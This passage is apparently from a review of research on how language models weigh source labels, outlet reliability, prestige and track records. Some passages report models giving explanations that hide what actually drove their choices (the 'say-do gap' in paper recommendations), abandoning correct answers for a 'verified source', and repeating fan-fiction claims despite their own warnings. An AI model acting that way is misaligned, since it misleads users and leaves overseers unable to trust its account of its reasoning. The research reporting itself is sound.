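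A model may use the label to guess something the text leaves out. In the shopping searches, some descriptions gave no price, and models justified their choices by saying that a particular shop was usually cheap. When Song and colleagues added the same price to both products, the favoured shop's advantage shrank in all five models tested but remained large in most of them. Qwen3.5 27B, for example, chose the favoured shop's product 96.4% of the time before the change and 93.6% after it. Telling the models that the shop had no connection to the price had almost no effect. Telling them that the other shop was usually cheap lowered the favoured shop's share by 7 to 23 percentage points. The models may have understood this description, or a favourable mention of the other shop may have been enough to change their choices.

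A source label can affect what a model believes much less than it affects which outlet's story the model chooses. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, such as a country's ratio of teachers to pupils in a given year. They then told the model that one of 132 real news outlets had given a different figure and asked for its answer again. Over nearly 670,000 trials, the size of the change in the model's answer had a rank correlation of only 0.03 with the outlet's reliability and 0.07 with its popularity. When two outlets made the same claim, the more reliable one moved the models further in just 51% or 52% of comparisons, against 50% by chance. Newer and larger models did no better on this measure.

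The different questions probably explain much of the difference between these results. A question about journalistic standards prompts a model to use the outlet's name, which is almost the only difference between two stories with the same content. A question about the number of teachers in Haiti does not mention the outlet's quality. The reliability scores also average everything an outlet publishes, and a partisan site has no obvious reason to misreport that number. A perfect reader might therefore distinguish less sharply between outlets on such questions than the scores suggest, though a correlation of 0.03 is still very low.

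### When the source does not fit the message

Germani and Spitale (2025) changed the stated nationality of a statement's author in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, a preprint of a study later published in *Science Advances*. Four models (o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral) wrote 4,800 statements on 24 social and political topics. Each model then rated its agreement with every statement under ten attributions, including no source, "a person" and "a person from China", for a total of 192,000 ratings.

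Without a source, average agreement was above 90% for every combination of writer and rater. Attributing the statements to a person from China lowered agreement in all four models. Agreement fell most in DeepSeek Reasoner, a Chinese model, by 6.2 points overall and 24.4 points on international relations. On one statement in favour of Taiwan's independence, its agreement fell from 85% to 0% when the source changed from "a person" to "a person from China". DeepSeek's explanation was that a Chinese person would be expected to support the One-China Principle, which treats Taiwan as part of China.

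Germani and Spitale call this an anti-Chinese bias. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (Loi, 2026) suggests that the models were reacting to a mismatch between the source and the position it takes. The results on the war in Gaza support Loi's explanation to some extent. On that topic, DeepSeek agreed slightly more with statements attributed to Chinese people, whereas a uniform prejudice would have lowered agreement on every topic.

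On Loi's reading, DeepSeek identified which position to expect from the source but drew a poor conclusion from it. A Chinese citizen who supports Taiwanese independence is arguing against the official line, possibly at personal risk. If that is informative at all, it should count in the statement's favour, as an outlet's admission does. DeepSeek instead rejected the statement completely because it departed from the expected position.

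To test whether the content matters in this way, Loi ran a preregistered study (its design was put on public record before the data came in) that crossed different sources with different texts and collected 2,976 ratings of argument strength. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol gave an argument about national security an average of 0.36 when it was attributed to CODEPINK, an antiwar group, and 0.64 when it was attributed to the College Republicans. For an argument about civil rights, the averages were 0.74 and 0.72. A general preference for the College Republicans can't explain this result, because it would have produced about the same gap for both arguments. Nor can a difference in quality between the arguments, because it would have affected both sources equally.

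An unexpected position from a source can raise a rating as well as lower it. In one conversation from Loi's earlier exploratory tests, Claude Sonnet 4 raised its rating of an argument for reforming Germany's limit on public debt from 0.65 to 0.75 when the source was Christian Lindner, a politician known for fiscal conservatism. Its stated reason was that his change of mind made the case more credible. In another conversation, it lowered its rating of an argument for keeping the limit from 0.65 to 0.60 when the source was Saskia Esken, a Social Democrat, because the position seemed inconsistent with her party's. Each result comes from a single conversation that presented several versions of the text in turn, so earlier ratings may have affected later ones.

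Loi also argues that a model should judge an argument's strength separately from its author's trustworthiness. Readers can examine the reasons an argument gives, so its author matters less than the source of a report that a town has fallen. A distant reader has nothing to examine in such a report, so the source may be most of the evidence.

### The word "propaganda"

No published experiment appears to keep a text fixed and change only whether the label calls the source "propaganda" or "state-controlled". An obscure one may exist, but the well-known experiments that swap labels vary names, nationalities, types of source or levels of expertise.

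Existing results do not allow a confident guess about what such an experiment would find, because a label such as "Chinese state news agency" identifies the source as both governmental and Chinese. Schuster and colleagues found that government sources ranked highest, whereas Germani and Spitale found that attribution to China lowered agreement on most foreign policy topics.

The word "propaganda" also differs from an outlet's name because it is an accusation. Governments often call each other's media propaganda, so a careful reader would want to know who wrote the label before relying on it. A model that accepted a text less often under the label "propaganda" might only be reacting to a negative word. An experiment would be more informative if it crossed the label with claims that flatter or embarrass the source's government, as Loi crossed sources with arguments.

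### Forced choices and wording

A well-controlled label swap proves that a model's answer depends on the label. It is less certain that the same effect would appear in ordinary use, since many of these experiments force the model to choose between options. Schuster and colleagues checked this by adding the answer "Can't be answered", which is arguably the right response when two unlabelled tables contradict each other. Eight of the 13 models gave it a probability below 10% when the tables were unlabelled. Adding source labels made little difference to most models' use of the option, and 11 of the 13 still ranked the source types in the same order, so the forced choice did not create their preferences.

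Label effects also appear when models answer in their own words. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, asked eight models trivia questions and added a note saying that "the verified source" gave a particular wrong answer. Seven models changed between 45% and 88% of their previously correct answers to the wrong one, while Gemini 3.1 Pro was unaffected. In most models, the same wrong answer had less influence when it came from a user who claimed to be an expert. Li, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions*, found a milder version of this difference when they attributed the same statements to either a user or a document. The document had more influence in 39 of 54 combinations of model and dataset, although calling something a document doesn't indicate whether it is reliable.

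The exact wording of a label can matter as much as the kind of source. Kumar and Chopra varied the wording of the note in tests of five open-weight models. In all five, a hedged suggestion changed the fewest answers and "verified" changed the most. But the note contained no evidence of verification, and a propaganda site can call its own claims verified without checking them. Wording also complicates the comparison between sources in Ravikiran and Vohra's audit, where the student "guessed" an option while the other sources "chose" one. Claude's low rate of switching for students may be due to the verb. The comparison between the expert and the majority is safer because both cues used "chose".

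Rewording a label can also help detect surface pattern matching, because two labels that mean the same thing should have the same effect. Khan and colleagues found that models often treated an outlet differently depending on whether the label gave its age or the equivalent founding year. GPT-4.1 Nano favoured the Associated Press's fact-checking service in 80% of comparisons when the label gave its name, but in only 53% when the label gave its handle on X, @apfactcheck.

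## Comparing what models say about a source with what they do with it

To test whether a model acts on its own judgement, researchers need to measure both its ratings and its behaviour for the same sources. Schuster and colleagues did this and found that the ratings contradicted the behaviour in about a fifth of cases. But their sources were invented, so the models had learned nothing about their reputations in training. Other experiments use websites, news outlets and journals that the models have learned about.

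### A bad source with and without a good one

Ahdritz and Kleiman published the SMeL Test in August 2025. Each of its documents has a web address and imitates a type of website: Encyclopaedia Britannica, the New York Times, Wikipedia, Reddit, the anonymous forum 4chan, a fan-fiction site, or a rambling conspiratorial text whose source is "Unknown".

The test has two tasks besides the lone-source task described earlier, in which the model has only an unreliable document to go on. In the contradiction task, a reliable and an unreliable document give slightly different figures, and the model should choose the reliable document's figure. In the summary task, the model writes about a subject using a reliable and an unreliable document, each containing a fact the other lacks. It should leave out the fact found only in the unreliable document.

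The table gives the percentage of errors when the unreliable document was fan fiction. In the last two columns, the reliable document imitated Britannica.

| Model | Fan fiction alone | Fan fiction contradicted by Britannica | Summary using both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.8 | 24.3 | 29.5 |
| o3 | 99.8 | 2.8 | 48.7 |
| o4-mini | 96.7 | 2.3 | 33.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (without reasoning) | 99.8 | 14.0 | 79.0 |
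| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.3 | 6.7 | 6.7 |

When given only a bad document, GPT-4o and o3 repeated its claims at least 99% of the time, whether the source was fan fiction, 4chan or an unattributed text. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so 37% of the time for 4chan, 47% for unattributed texts and 71% for fan fiction. When a reliable document contradicted the bad one, o3 made errors in at most 8% of cases in 11 of 12 pairings. The exception was Wikipedia against an unattributed text, where it made errors in 27.7% of cases. So o3 usually favored the reliable document when it had both, but it almost never rejected a bad document when that was the only one it had.

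The fan-fiction documents are stories and the Britannica ones are encyclopedia articles, so a model could pick the right document by its style without using the address. Ahdritz and Kleiman partly addressed this with 413 pairs of real news articles on the same events. One article in each pair came from Reuters and the other from a website that PolitiFact or Wikipedia considered unreliable. They inserted conflicting versions of an invented detail, such as the colour of a politician's shirt, into the two articles. The models did worse when both articles were written as news. GPT-4o's error rate was 28.8%, compared with an average of 20.3% on the artificial documents, and Gemini's was 24.0%, compared with 9.3%. This suggests that differences in style had been helping them.

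Most of Gemini's errors on the real articles were refusals to choose. For example, it answered "I don't know" when asked whether Colin Powell's shirt was yellow or pink, but when the researchers asked it to explain that answer, it replied that the Reuters document was more trustworthy than the other one.

The order of the documents also affected accuracy, though it has nothing to do with reliability. When the models were given a Wikipedia document and a Reddit document, GPT-4o was roughly 15 to 29 percentage points more accurate if the Wikipedia document came second, while Llama 3.3 70B was 12 to 27 points more accurate if the Wikipedia document came first.

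### When repeating a lone source is reasonable

The 99% figures may make the models look more credulous than they are. Stories often contain true background details, and in the fan-fiction example the mother remembers the agency's budget from something she read. If nothing else in the context gives the budget, the story's figure could be the best available guess.

Suppose, for illustration, that the budget could be any of 100 equally likely figures and that stories of this kind get such details right 20% of the time. After reading the story, a model should give the story's figure a probability of 20% and each of the other 99 figures less than 1%. The story's figure is by far the best single guess, even though it is probably wrong.

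Whether a model should state that guess depends on its instructions. Ahdritz and Kleiman told the models to write "I don't know" if they did not know the answer. Someone who is 20% sure does not know, so by that standard the models failed. But they also told the models to write nothing except the answer, which ruled out a reply such as "according to a fan-fiction story", which a careful person might give. They describe their instructions as an explicit warning to ignore anything not clearly trustworthy, but they only asked the models to judge the quality of sources and "discard those that are less trustworthy". That instruction is unclear when only one document bears on the question, because it doesn't specify what to compare that document with.

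The lone-source task therefore cannot distinguish a model that believes fan fiction from one that guesses when it should abstain. Asking the model for a probability would help, as would a control in which the lone document imitates Britannica. Without that control, even Gemini's abstentions are hard to interpret, because models sometimes suspected that the subjects were fictional and might have abstained whatever the source. Gemini's abstentions did depend partly on the documents, since they were far more frequent with 4chan than with fan fiction.

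This defence is much weaker for the summary task, because the model had a reliable document to work from and could have left the doubtful fact out. It could also have named the source, although the scoring counted any appearance of the fact as an error, even with a warning. In this task o3 did worse than GPT-4o in 11 of 12 pairings.

In its reasoning for one summary, Gemini 2.5 Pro made a judgement about a source and then did not follow it. The fan-fiction document mentioned a "Climate Resilience Grant Program" that the Wikipedia-style document did not. Early in its reasoning, Gemini wrote that fan fiction is creative writing and that it should use the document cautiously, perhaps only if another source confirmed it. No other source did, but Gemini's draft still mentioned that the agency may fund local projects through grants, and the final summary named the programme. The summary kept the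 word "may", so Gemini had perhaps discounted the claim a little, but a reader could not tell that it came from a story. Ahdritz and Kleiman report that Gemini often failed to follow its own warnings in this way.

### How far a source moves an answer

The SMeL Test records whether a model repeats a claim. Learn2Discern, which Ashkinaze and colleagues released in July 2026, measures how far a claim moves the model's answer. In that experiment, models answered numerical questions (the prior), were told that a news outlet had given a different figure, and answered again (the posterior).

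The outlet's figure was either the true value or a third, half, double or triple that value. The researchers assigned the figures without regard to an outlet's reliability, so a respected newspaper was as likely as a fringe website to be given a false one.

Two quantities describe each trial:

update = |posterior − prior|

improvement = |prior − truth| − |claim − truth|

For example, Africa has 54 countries. If a model first answers 50 and an outlet says 108, accepting the claim would increase the model's error from 4 to 54, so the improvement is 4 − 54 = −50. If the outlet says 54, the improvement is 4 − 0 = 4. If the model changes its answer from 50 to 60, its update is 10.

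Ashkinaze and colleagues use these quantities to define three measures. Source discernment is the rank correlation between the size of the update and the outlet's professional reliability score. Truth discernment is the rank correlation between the update and the improvement. Correct defence is how often a model that started with the right answer keeps it when an outlet gives a wrong one. Most chatbot users seem to want source discernment. In the final round of a survey for the study, 96% of 144 Americans agreed that chatbots should give more weight to more reliable sources.

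| Model | Source discernment | Truth discernment | Correct defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.87 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5 | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.92 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.78 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.03 | −0.25 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.02 | −0.01 | 0.54 |

Source discernment was between 0.02 and 0.06 in all 13 models. The other two measures varied much more. A model can do well on them without considering the source, because knowing the answer and recognising an absurd figure raise its scores.

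The correlations of 0.02 to 0.06 are low partly because Ashkinaze and colleagues pooled the raw updates from all the questions, whose answers differ enormously in size. An update on pupils per teacher might be 5, while one on a country's population might be 5 million. A model with perfect discernment might always move twice as far for a reliable outlet as for an unreliable one. If it were tested with one outlet of each kind on ten questions whose answers were on completely different scales, the ranking of its updates would depend almost entirely on the question, and its pooled correlation would be only about 0.09. The researchers capped the most extreme updates, but this does not remove the problem.

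Their other measure of source use avoids this problem by comparing outlets only within the same question. On that measure, the more reliable outlet won just 51% or 52% of comparisons. Counting a tie as half a win for each outlet pulls this score towards 50%, and ties were probably common, since the models kept their first answer in 48% of trials. But ties cannot explain the whole result. Even if four fifths of the comparisons were ties, a score of 52% would mean that the more reliable outlet won only 60% of the rest. The models did use reliability very little, though the pooled correlation makes it seem that they used it even less than they did.

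### Misjudging a source and failing to apply the judgement

A model could show low source discernment because its estimates of outlets' reliability are wrong or because it fails to use accurate ones. To distinguish these causes, Ashkinaze and colleagues reran the experiment with a prompt that asked the model to rate the outlet's reliability from 0 to 1 before giving its posterior.

| What they compared | Rank correlation |
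|---|---|
| The model's ratings and professional ratings | 0.41 |
| The size of the update and professional ratings | 0.09 |
| The size of the update and the model's own ratings | 0.46 |

The correlation of 0.41 shows that misjudging outlets is part of the problem. It is a little below the 0.50 that Yang and Menczer found for a much larger set of websites. Ashkinaze and colleagues conclude from the 0.46 that models also fail to apply their own ratings, since a model that followed them perfectly would score 1.

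The 0.46 is difficult to interpret because the model reads the outlet's claim in the prompt before rating the outlet, so the rating may depend on the claim. If an outlet says that Africa has 162 countries, the absurd figure might lead a model both to give the outlet a low rating and to leave its own answer unchanged. The rating and the update would then agree even if the outlet's name had no effect on either.

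The prompt also tells the model to update "significantly" for highly reliable sources and "minimally" for less reliable ones. The model then writes its rating, reasoning and new answer in a single reply. The 0.46 therefore measures how well a model follows an instruction to make its answer fit a rating it has just written. It does not show how much a model uses its opinion of an outlet when nobody asks for that opinion, as is normal in conversation.

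A rough calculation also suggests that the 0.46 is too high. If a model's rating depended only on the outlet, and professional ratings affected the update only through the model's rating, the correlation between updates and professional ratings should be about 0.41 × 0.46, or 0.19, but the researchers found 0.09. Rank correlations do not have to multiply this way, but we would expect a shortfall if models rated the same outlet differently from one trial to the next.

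Pooling questions of different sizes shifts the figure in the other direction, because even a model that followed its ratings perfectly could not reach 1. The experiment therefore shows that both failures occur, but not how much each contributes. A cleaner version would collect the ratings in separate conversations, before the model sees any claim, and compare updates only within a question.

### Prestige in explanations and in choices

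A model may also express its opinion of a source when it explains a choice. *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation* (Jinadu, Ghazvinian and colleagues, September 2026) compared such explanations with what actually affected the choices of eight models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model received a research question and ten computer science papers, recommended one, and explained its recommendation in two or three sentences. For each paper, it received the title, abstract, venue (the journal or conference that published it) and citation count, along with the authors' institutions and h-indices, which measure how much other researchers cite them.

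The researchers then swapped these signs between high-prestige and low-prestige papers, leaving the titles and abstracts unchanged. The models changed their recommendation in 39.2% of cases. The rate was 22.4% for GPT-5.4, 24.8% for Claude and 26.9% for Gemini, compared with 63.2% for Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model.

They also tried two instructions meant to reduce the effect of prestige. The milder one was to disregard author fame, institutions, h-indices and citation counts. The stronger one was to disregard venues as well and judge the abstract alone.

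| Instruction | Explanations that mention prestige | Recommendations that changed after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.6% | 44.2% |
| Milder | 13.4% | 41.9% |
| Stronger | 7.6% | 31.4% |

Under the stronger instruction, mentions of prestige fell by three quarters, while changed recommendations fell by less than a third. Jinadu and colleagues call this a "say-do gap" and warn that anyone who checks only the explanations will underestimate the effect of prestige. The swap changed GPT-5.4's and Claude's choices about equally often, but GPT-5.4 mentioned prestige in 8.3% of its explanations and Claude in 17.5%.

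The warning is sound, but the size of the gap is uncertain. Both instructions told the models to justify their choice by technical merit or research content alone, so a model could obey by changing only its explanation. The milder instruction did not mention venues, which had the strongest influence in the researchers' pilot study, so a model could follow it fully and still favour famous conferences.

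Some recommendations would also change if a researcher asked the same question twice, because the models ran at settings that let their answers vary. The reported rates include those changes, which no instruction about prestige could remove. Only 40.9% of the changes after a swap went towards a paper with more prestige. When the researchers inflated the credentials of middling papers in a further experiment, 68.2% of the changes went towards more prestige, which is better evidence that models favour it. Even then, GPT-5.4 and Claude picked the inflated papers slightly less often than chance. The evidence is therefore much stronger for some of the small models than for these two.

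### Why ratings and behaviour differ

The gap has at least four possible explanations. A model may copy whatever answer its context contains. It may have learned a source's reputation but not retrieve it while answering a question about something else. It may retrieve the reputation but not apply it. Or it may be right to discount secondhand reports, whichever outlet they mention.

Copying fits the lone-source results well, and also Schuster and colleagues' finding that showing a table twice can outweigh a better source. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues, October 2026) tested three small models on multiple-choice questions, adding a hint that a professor, the user's friend or the user's dog thought a particular option was correct. The models became more likely to choose that option even when the hint came from the dog.

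When a model's initial probability for the option was between 10% and 90%, the hint multiplied the option's odds by roughly the same factor on average. Bayes' theorem also multiplies the odds by a factor, the likelihood ratio. That factor should depend on how reliable the source is, but here it varied only slightly between sources. It was somewhat larger for the professor and almost identical for the friend and the dog.

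Guo and colleagues then told two of the models, Qwen 3.5 2B and Gemma 4 E2B, how often the source was right. On a question with four options, a source that is right 25% of the time does no better than chance, so its hint should have no effect. If the source is never right, the option it hints at must be wrong. Both models still moved towards the hinted option in both cases.

A hint that the answer was *not* a particular option moved the models away from that option, so they were not merely repeating a letter from the prompt. But they did not draw the same conclusion from a source's accuracy of 0%. Guo and colleagues suggest that training which rewards a model for agreeing with hints could produce this behaviour. When they rewarded a small artificial model equally for following an informative and an uninformative source, it learned to follow both, though it still followed the informative one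 more.

The prompt stated the source's reliability, so a failure to recall it cannot explain these results. However, the models had only 2 or 3 billion parameters, and some larger models do better. In Ravikiran and Vohra's audit, Gemma 4 31B responded strongly to a source's stated accuracy, but Qwen3 32B did not. The ability to apply a stated reliability seems to vary between models, and larger models do not always have it.

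If the main problem were recall, asking a model to rate the source first should remove most of the gap. In Learn2Discern, doing so raised the pooled correlation with professional ratings from about 0.03 to 0.09. The pooled measure may hide some of the improvement, but the prompt also told the model how to use the rating, so it tested more than recall. A contradiction between documents may be a better reminder because it gives the model a reason to compare sources. This could be why o3 did so well on the contradiction task and so badly on the lone-source one.

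In both its fan-fiction summary and its answer about the shirt, Gemini seems to have recalled a judgement but not applied it. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) similarly found that models could often detect fabricated statistics on their own but still credited them when combining several sources. Written reasoning is imperfect evidence for this explanation, since it may not reflect what determined the answer. A model could write a warning about fan fiction because such warnings are common in text about sources, even if the warning has no connection to the sentence it writes later.

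One possible explanation is that the models treat the attribution as hearsay. In Learn2Discern, a user says that an outlet gave a figure, and the model can't check whether it did, so giving the attribution little weight might be reasonable. Ashkinaze and colleagues tested this explanation on GPT-4.1 Mini and GPT-5 Mini by changing the wording in 2,000 trials per model. One version told the model that it had searched the web and verified that the outlet gave the figure, and another presented the claim as a search result. Neither version significantly changed source discernment, which stayed between 0.00 and 0.04. On its own, this is weak evidence against the hearsay explanation, because the test used only two small models and the same insensitive pooled measure.

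A stronger argument against the hearsay explanation is that the 13 models changed their answers in more than half of all trials, and moved away from the truth more often than towards it. A model that discounted secondhand reports would rarely change its answer. The claims also had almost the same effect whichever outlet they came from. The explanation cannot apply to the SMeL Test either, because there the models read the documents directly.

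No single explanation covers all the results. Copying best explains what the small models did with the dog's hints, and it probably explains much of the results on the lone-source task. It does not explain why o3 usually chose the right document when two disagreed. Failing to apply a judgement fits the Gemini examples best, but two examples are too few to show how common that failure is.

### Prompts and reasoning that narrow the gap

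The most direct remedy is to ask the model to rate the source first. Ashkinaze and colleagues recommend this because it takes little effort, and their results support a modest benefit. *ConflictScore* (2026) reports a smaller one from a preliminary experiment with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The model's score rose from 85.03 to 85.19 when it was prompted to assess the trustworthiness of retrieved documents before it rewrote its answers. Such a small change could easily be due to chance.

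Ashkinaze and colleagues also asked models to treat the task as Bayesian updating and to weigh the outlet's claim by how reliable the outlet was. This improved source discernment, but the models updated too much overall and gave up correct answers more often. Asking a model to decide first whether its original answer was right helped it keep correct answers, but this step does not involve judging the source.

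Warning models about sources can have no effect, or can make them rely less on good sources as well as bad ones. Pradhan and Goley told six models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, to think carefully and evaluate all sources critically, and this made no meaningful difference. More specific instructions to check the statistics made some models rely less on a source with impossible figures, but all of those models also relied less on a source with valid figures. In signal detection terms, the instructions shifted the criterion without improving sensitivity.

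In Jinadu and colleagues' study, the milder instruction to ignore prestige raised the rate of changed recommendations by 2.4 to 4.8 percentage points in GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. The increase was statistically significant only for the three models combined. The stronger instruction lowered the rate in all eight models. A company that adds a sentence about source quality to its chatbot's instructions should therefore measure the effect on the chatbot's answers, because a reassuring change in its explanations is weak evidence that the answers have improved.

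Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, handled contradictions better in the SMeL Test. OpenAI's o3-mini made errors in 1% to 8% of cases, depending on the pair of sources, while GPT-4o, which does not reason in this way, made errors in 10% to 34%. Ahdritz and Kleiman think reasoning lets a model base its answer on a judgement it has already written down. But on the lone-source task, o3-mini and o3 both failed at least 98% of the time. Because these comparisons are between different models, something other than reasoning may explain the differences. Learn2Discern tested the same models with and without a prompt to think step by step. The prompt improved truth discernment but did not improve source discernment as much.

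Jinadu and colleagues switched off Gemini's reasoning and ran GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in their default chat modes. Their results therefore do not show whether reasoning would make recent models less influenced by prestige.

No one appears to have published comparable results for the flagship models of late 2026. Results from older models give no clear reason to expect newer ones to use sources better, since GPT-5 had lower source discernment than GPT-4o.

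## Experiments that supply a track record or a motive

A model can repeat what others have written about a familiar source. To test whether it can judge a source for itself, researchers invent one and supply evidence about it. Some give the source a history of right and wrong answers, and others give it a reason to mislead. In both cases the model has to work out from the evidence how far to trust the source, which is harder than using a stated accuracy rate.

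### Two river forecasters

Guan (2026), in *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, told six models about a fictional village, Harrow, where two men, Oren and Teo, predict the state of the river each week. The prompt included a 20-week log of both men's yes-or-no forecasts and what the river did. One man was right in 18 of the 20 weeks and the other in 10, which is no better than tossing a coin. Guan varied which man had the better record so neither name had an advantage.

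The models then rated how likely claims were to be true, from 0 to 100. Each claim came from the better forecaster, came from the worse forecaster or had no source. Some were new river forecasts. Others came in eight pairs, with one claim explaining an event by a natural cause and the other explaining the same event by a spirit. In one pair, a summer fever either starts in the goat pens or comes from the spirits of the burial ground. The models never learned the true cause of any of these events.

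The middle three columns of the table show how many points higher the models rated a claim when it came from the better forecaster instead of the worse one.

| Model | New river forecasts | Natural causes | Spiritual causes | Rating of spiritual claims that nobody made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | 41.1 | 18.2 | 1.9 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.8 | 22.7 | −0.1 | 4.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8 | 24.5 | 0.3 | 3.7 |
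| DeepSeek-V3 | 29.2 | 30.3 | 5.8 | 7.0 |
| GPT-5 | 19.3 | 20.2 | 3.5 | 5.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.5 | 3.3 | 0.0 | 0.3 |

All six models gave more weight to the better forecaster's new river forecasts. If an outcome is otherwise as likely as not, a forecast from a man who is right 90% of the time should raise its probability to 90%, while one from the coin-tosser should leave it at 50%, a gap of about 40 points. Qwen and Sonnet came close to this gap, while GPT-5 and Llama fell well short. GPT-5 also put the better forecaster's record at about 14 correct weeks instead of 18, which may partly explain its smaller gap.

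Five models also trusted the better forecaster more on natural causes, but hardly more on spiritual ones. Llama barely used the record for anything except new forecasts. It did not favour the better forecaster even on other facts about the river, such as whether the ford used to be deeper.

### Good judgement or a stereotype about spirits

Someone's skill at predicting a river is poor evidence that they are right about ghosts, so the five models may have been right to ignore the track record when rating spiritual claims. But a model that gives low ratings to all claims involving spirits, regardless of the source, would produce the same result.

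The low starting point explains only part of the result. If a model gives a claim a probability of 5% and fully trusts a source that is right 90% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.1, or 9, and the probability should rise to 32%. The probability should stay unchanged only if it starts at zero, as Qwen's did.

Guan tested this by telling the models that they had lived in Harrow all their lives and that everyone there knew spirits existed. The models then rated spiritual claims that nobody had made between 26 and 63. For Haiku, Sonnet and GPT-5, the better track record still added only 5 to 9 points to spiritual claims, compared with 25 or 26 to natural ones. DeepSeek showed a smaller gap in the same direction. Qwen's gap disappeared, which is consistent with its starting rating having been the only obstacle.

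Guan also varied whether the better forecaster attributed his success to reading a marked post in the water or to a river spirit that showed him what would happen. In the original version of the experiment, crediting the spirit reduced his advantage on natural causes by about 5 to 18 points in every model and barely increased it on spiritual ones.

In the village of believers, however, crediting the spirit raised his advantage on spiritual claims from 2.0 to 20.8 points in Sonnet. This is the experiment's best evidence of good judgement, because if spirits exist and a man has been right 18 times by listening to one, his record is relevant to what spirits do. But no other model clearly showed the same effect, and Guan collected only one response per prompt in this version.

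Some results on natural claims look less sensible. GPT-5 and DeepSeek gave the record more weight on the causes of fevers and blights than on other facts about the river, even though a river forecaster ought to know more about the river. DeepSeek also rated claims about God and the afterlife 31.5 points higher when they came from the better forecaster.

The experiment therefore rules out the low starting point as a full explanation for most of the models, but it does not show whether they judged relevance or followed a stereotype. Guan proposes giving one informant a good record on predictions about spirits and another a good record on predictions about nature, then testing both on the same claims. A model that judges relevance should trust each informant on the subject where he has a good record.

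### Scientists and gurus

Guan's other two studies give some reason to suspect a stereotype. One used statements that sound profound but mean nothing, such as "It is in refining that we are guided." The statements came from an earlier experiment, in which 10,195 people in 24 countries rated them 4.34 out of 7 for credibility when they were attributed to a scientist and 3.69 when they were attributed to a spiritual leader.

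The six models answered both as themselves and as 301 of the original participants, giving 12 combinations. In 10, the models found the spiritual leader more credible than the scientist, and in the other two they rated them about equally. Guan then rewrote the statements in the vocabulary of physics, keeping them just as meaningless. The spiritual leader's ratings fell in all 12 combinations, and the models now found the scientist more credible in 10.

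There was nothing relevant for either speaker to know, so the models were matching the speaker's job to the statement's vocabulary, which is surface pattern matching. But the study used only two statements of each kind, so it cannot show how general this is. A model might also interpret "credible" to mean that the statement sounds like something the speaker would say.

The other study asked how confident people would be in one of their own beliefs after a trusted expert called its mechanism "a mystery". People's confidence in religious beliefs fell by 0.61 points on a seven-point scale, while the ratings from models answering as the same people changed by −0.25 to +0.09. For scientific beliefs, people's confidence fell by 1.13 points and the models' ratings fell by 1.01 to 1.58. The difference between religion and science was larger for the models than for people, perhaps because writers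 accept mystery in religion but treat it as a gap to fill in science.

### Learning from past answers

In *Epistemic Context Learning*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can learn which other AI models to trust. A model saw each of its peers' answers to five earlier questions, then their answers to a new one. The history did not mark which answers were correct, so the model had to work that out from its own knowledge.

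To check whether models used the history, the researchers had the peer that had always been right answer the final question wrongly, and the peer that had always been wrong answer it correctly. A model that relied on the history should then do much worse. Two small models, which the researchers had trained by rewarding correct final answers, mostly did not. When the peers also showed their reasoning, the reversal changed accuracy by at most 5.4 percentage points. Ignoring the history is partly reasonable in that case, because the model can check the reasoning. When the peers gave only answers, accuracy fell by 8 to 11 points in three of four tests and rose by 8 in the other.

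Zhou and colleagues then split the task into two steps. The model first saw only the history and named the most trustworthy peer, then answered the new question using its own summary instead of the history. On difficult general-knowledge questions with four peers, Gemini 3 Flash named the reliable peer 97.8% of the time and GPT-5 Mini 98.9% of the time. When that peer gave a wrong answer, Gemini's accuracy fell from 97.8% to 66.7%, but GPT-5 Mini's fell only from 87.8% to 78.9%. The two models recognised the reliable peer about equally well but differed in how much they relied on it.

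Gemini's drop suggests a weakness in trusting a good record. An outlet could report accurately for years and then lie when it mattered. A model can also check the outlet's record only on questions that the model can already answer correctly. A reader also has to know the outlet's motives to predict which of its reports are likely to be false.

### Advice from people who stand to gain

Calling an outlet propaganda is a claim about its motive. Experiments that give a source a motive therefore come closest to testing whether models understand the idea of propaganda, even though their sources are salespeople and doctors rather than media outlets.

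Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, began with a guessing game. Two players estimated how many more blue circles than yellow ones were in an image, and the second player's image was harder to read. After guessing, the second player saw either advice from the first player or the first player's real answer, which it had supposedly spied on. As the second player, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both moved further towards the spied answer than towards the advice, and further when the players shared the reward than when they competed. However, the instructions stated that the advice did not have to be honest, which was a strong hint.

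The next experiment compared models with a mathematical account of how a rational listener treats advice. It assumes that a speaker cares about both the listener's benefit and their own:

speaker's goal = λ × listener's benefit + (1 − λ) × speaker's benefit

Here λ is the speaker's benevolence, which is 0 for a purely selfish speaker and 1 for one who cares only about the listener. The probability that the speaker gives a piece of advice is proportional to exp(β × the value of the goal if the listener follows that advice), where β measures how consistently the speaker pursues the goal. The listener then infers the product's quality from the advice.

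Suppose, with invented numbers, that a good credit card is worth 1 unit to the listener and a bad one is worth −1. The speaker has a benevolence of 0.5, β is 2, and rejecting the card is worth 0 to both people. Without a bonus, the speaker recommends a good card with probability 0.73 and a bad one with probability 0.27, so a listener who starts at 50% should become 73% confident that the card is good. If the speaker earns a bonus worth 4 units for recommending the card, the probabilities become 0.99 and 0.95, and the listener's confidence should rise only to 51%, because the speaker would recommend almost any card, good or bad.

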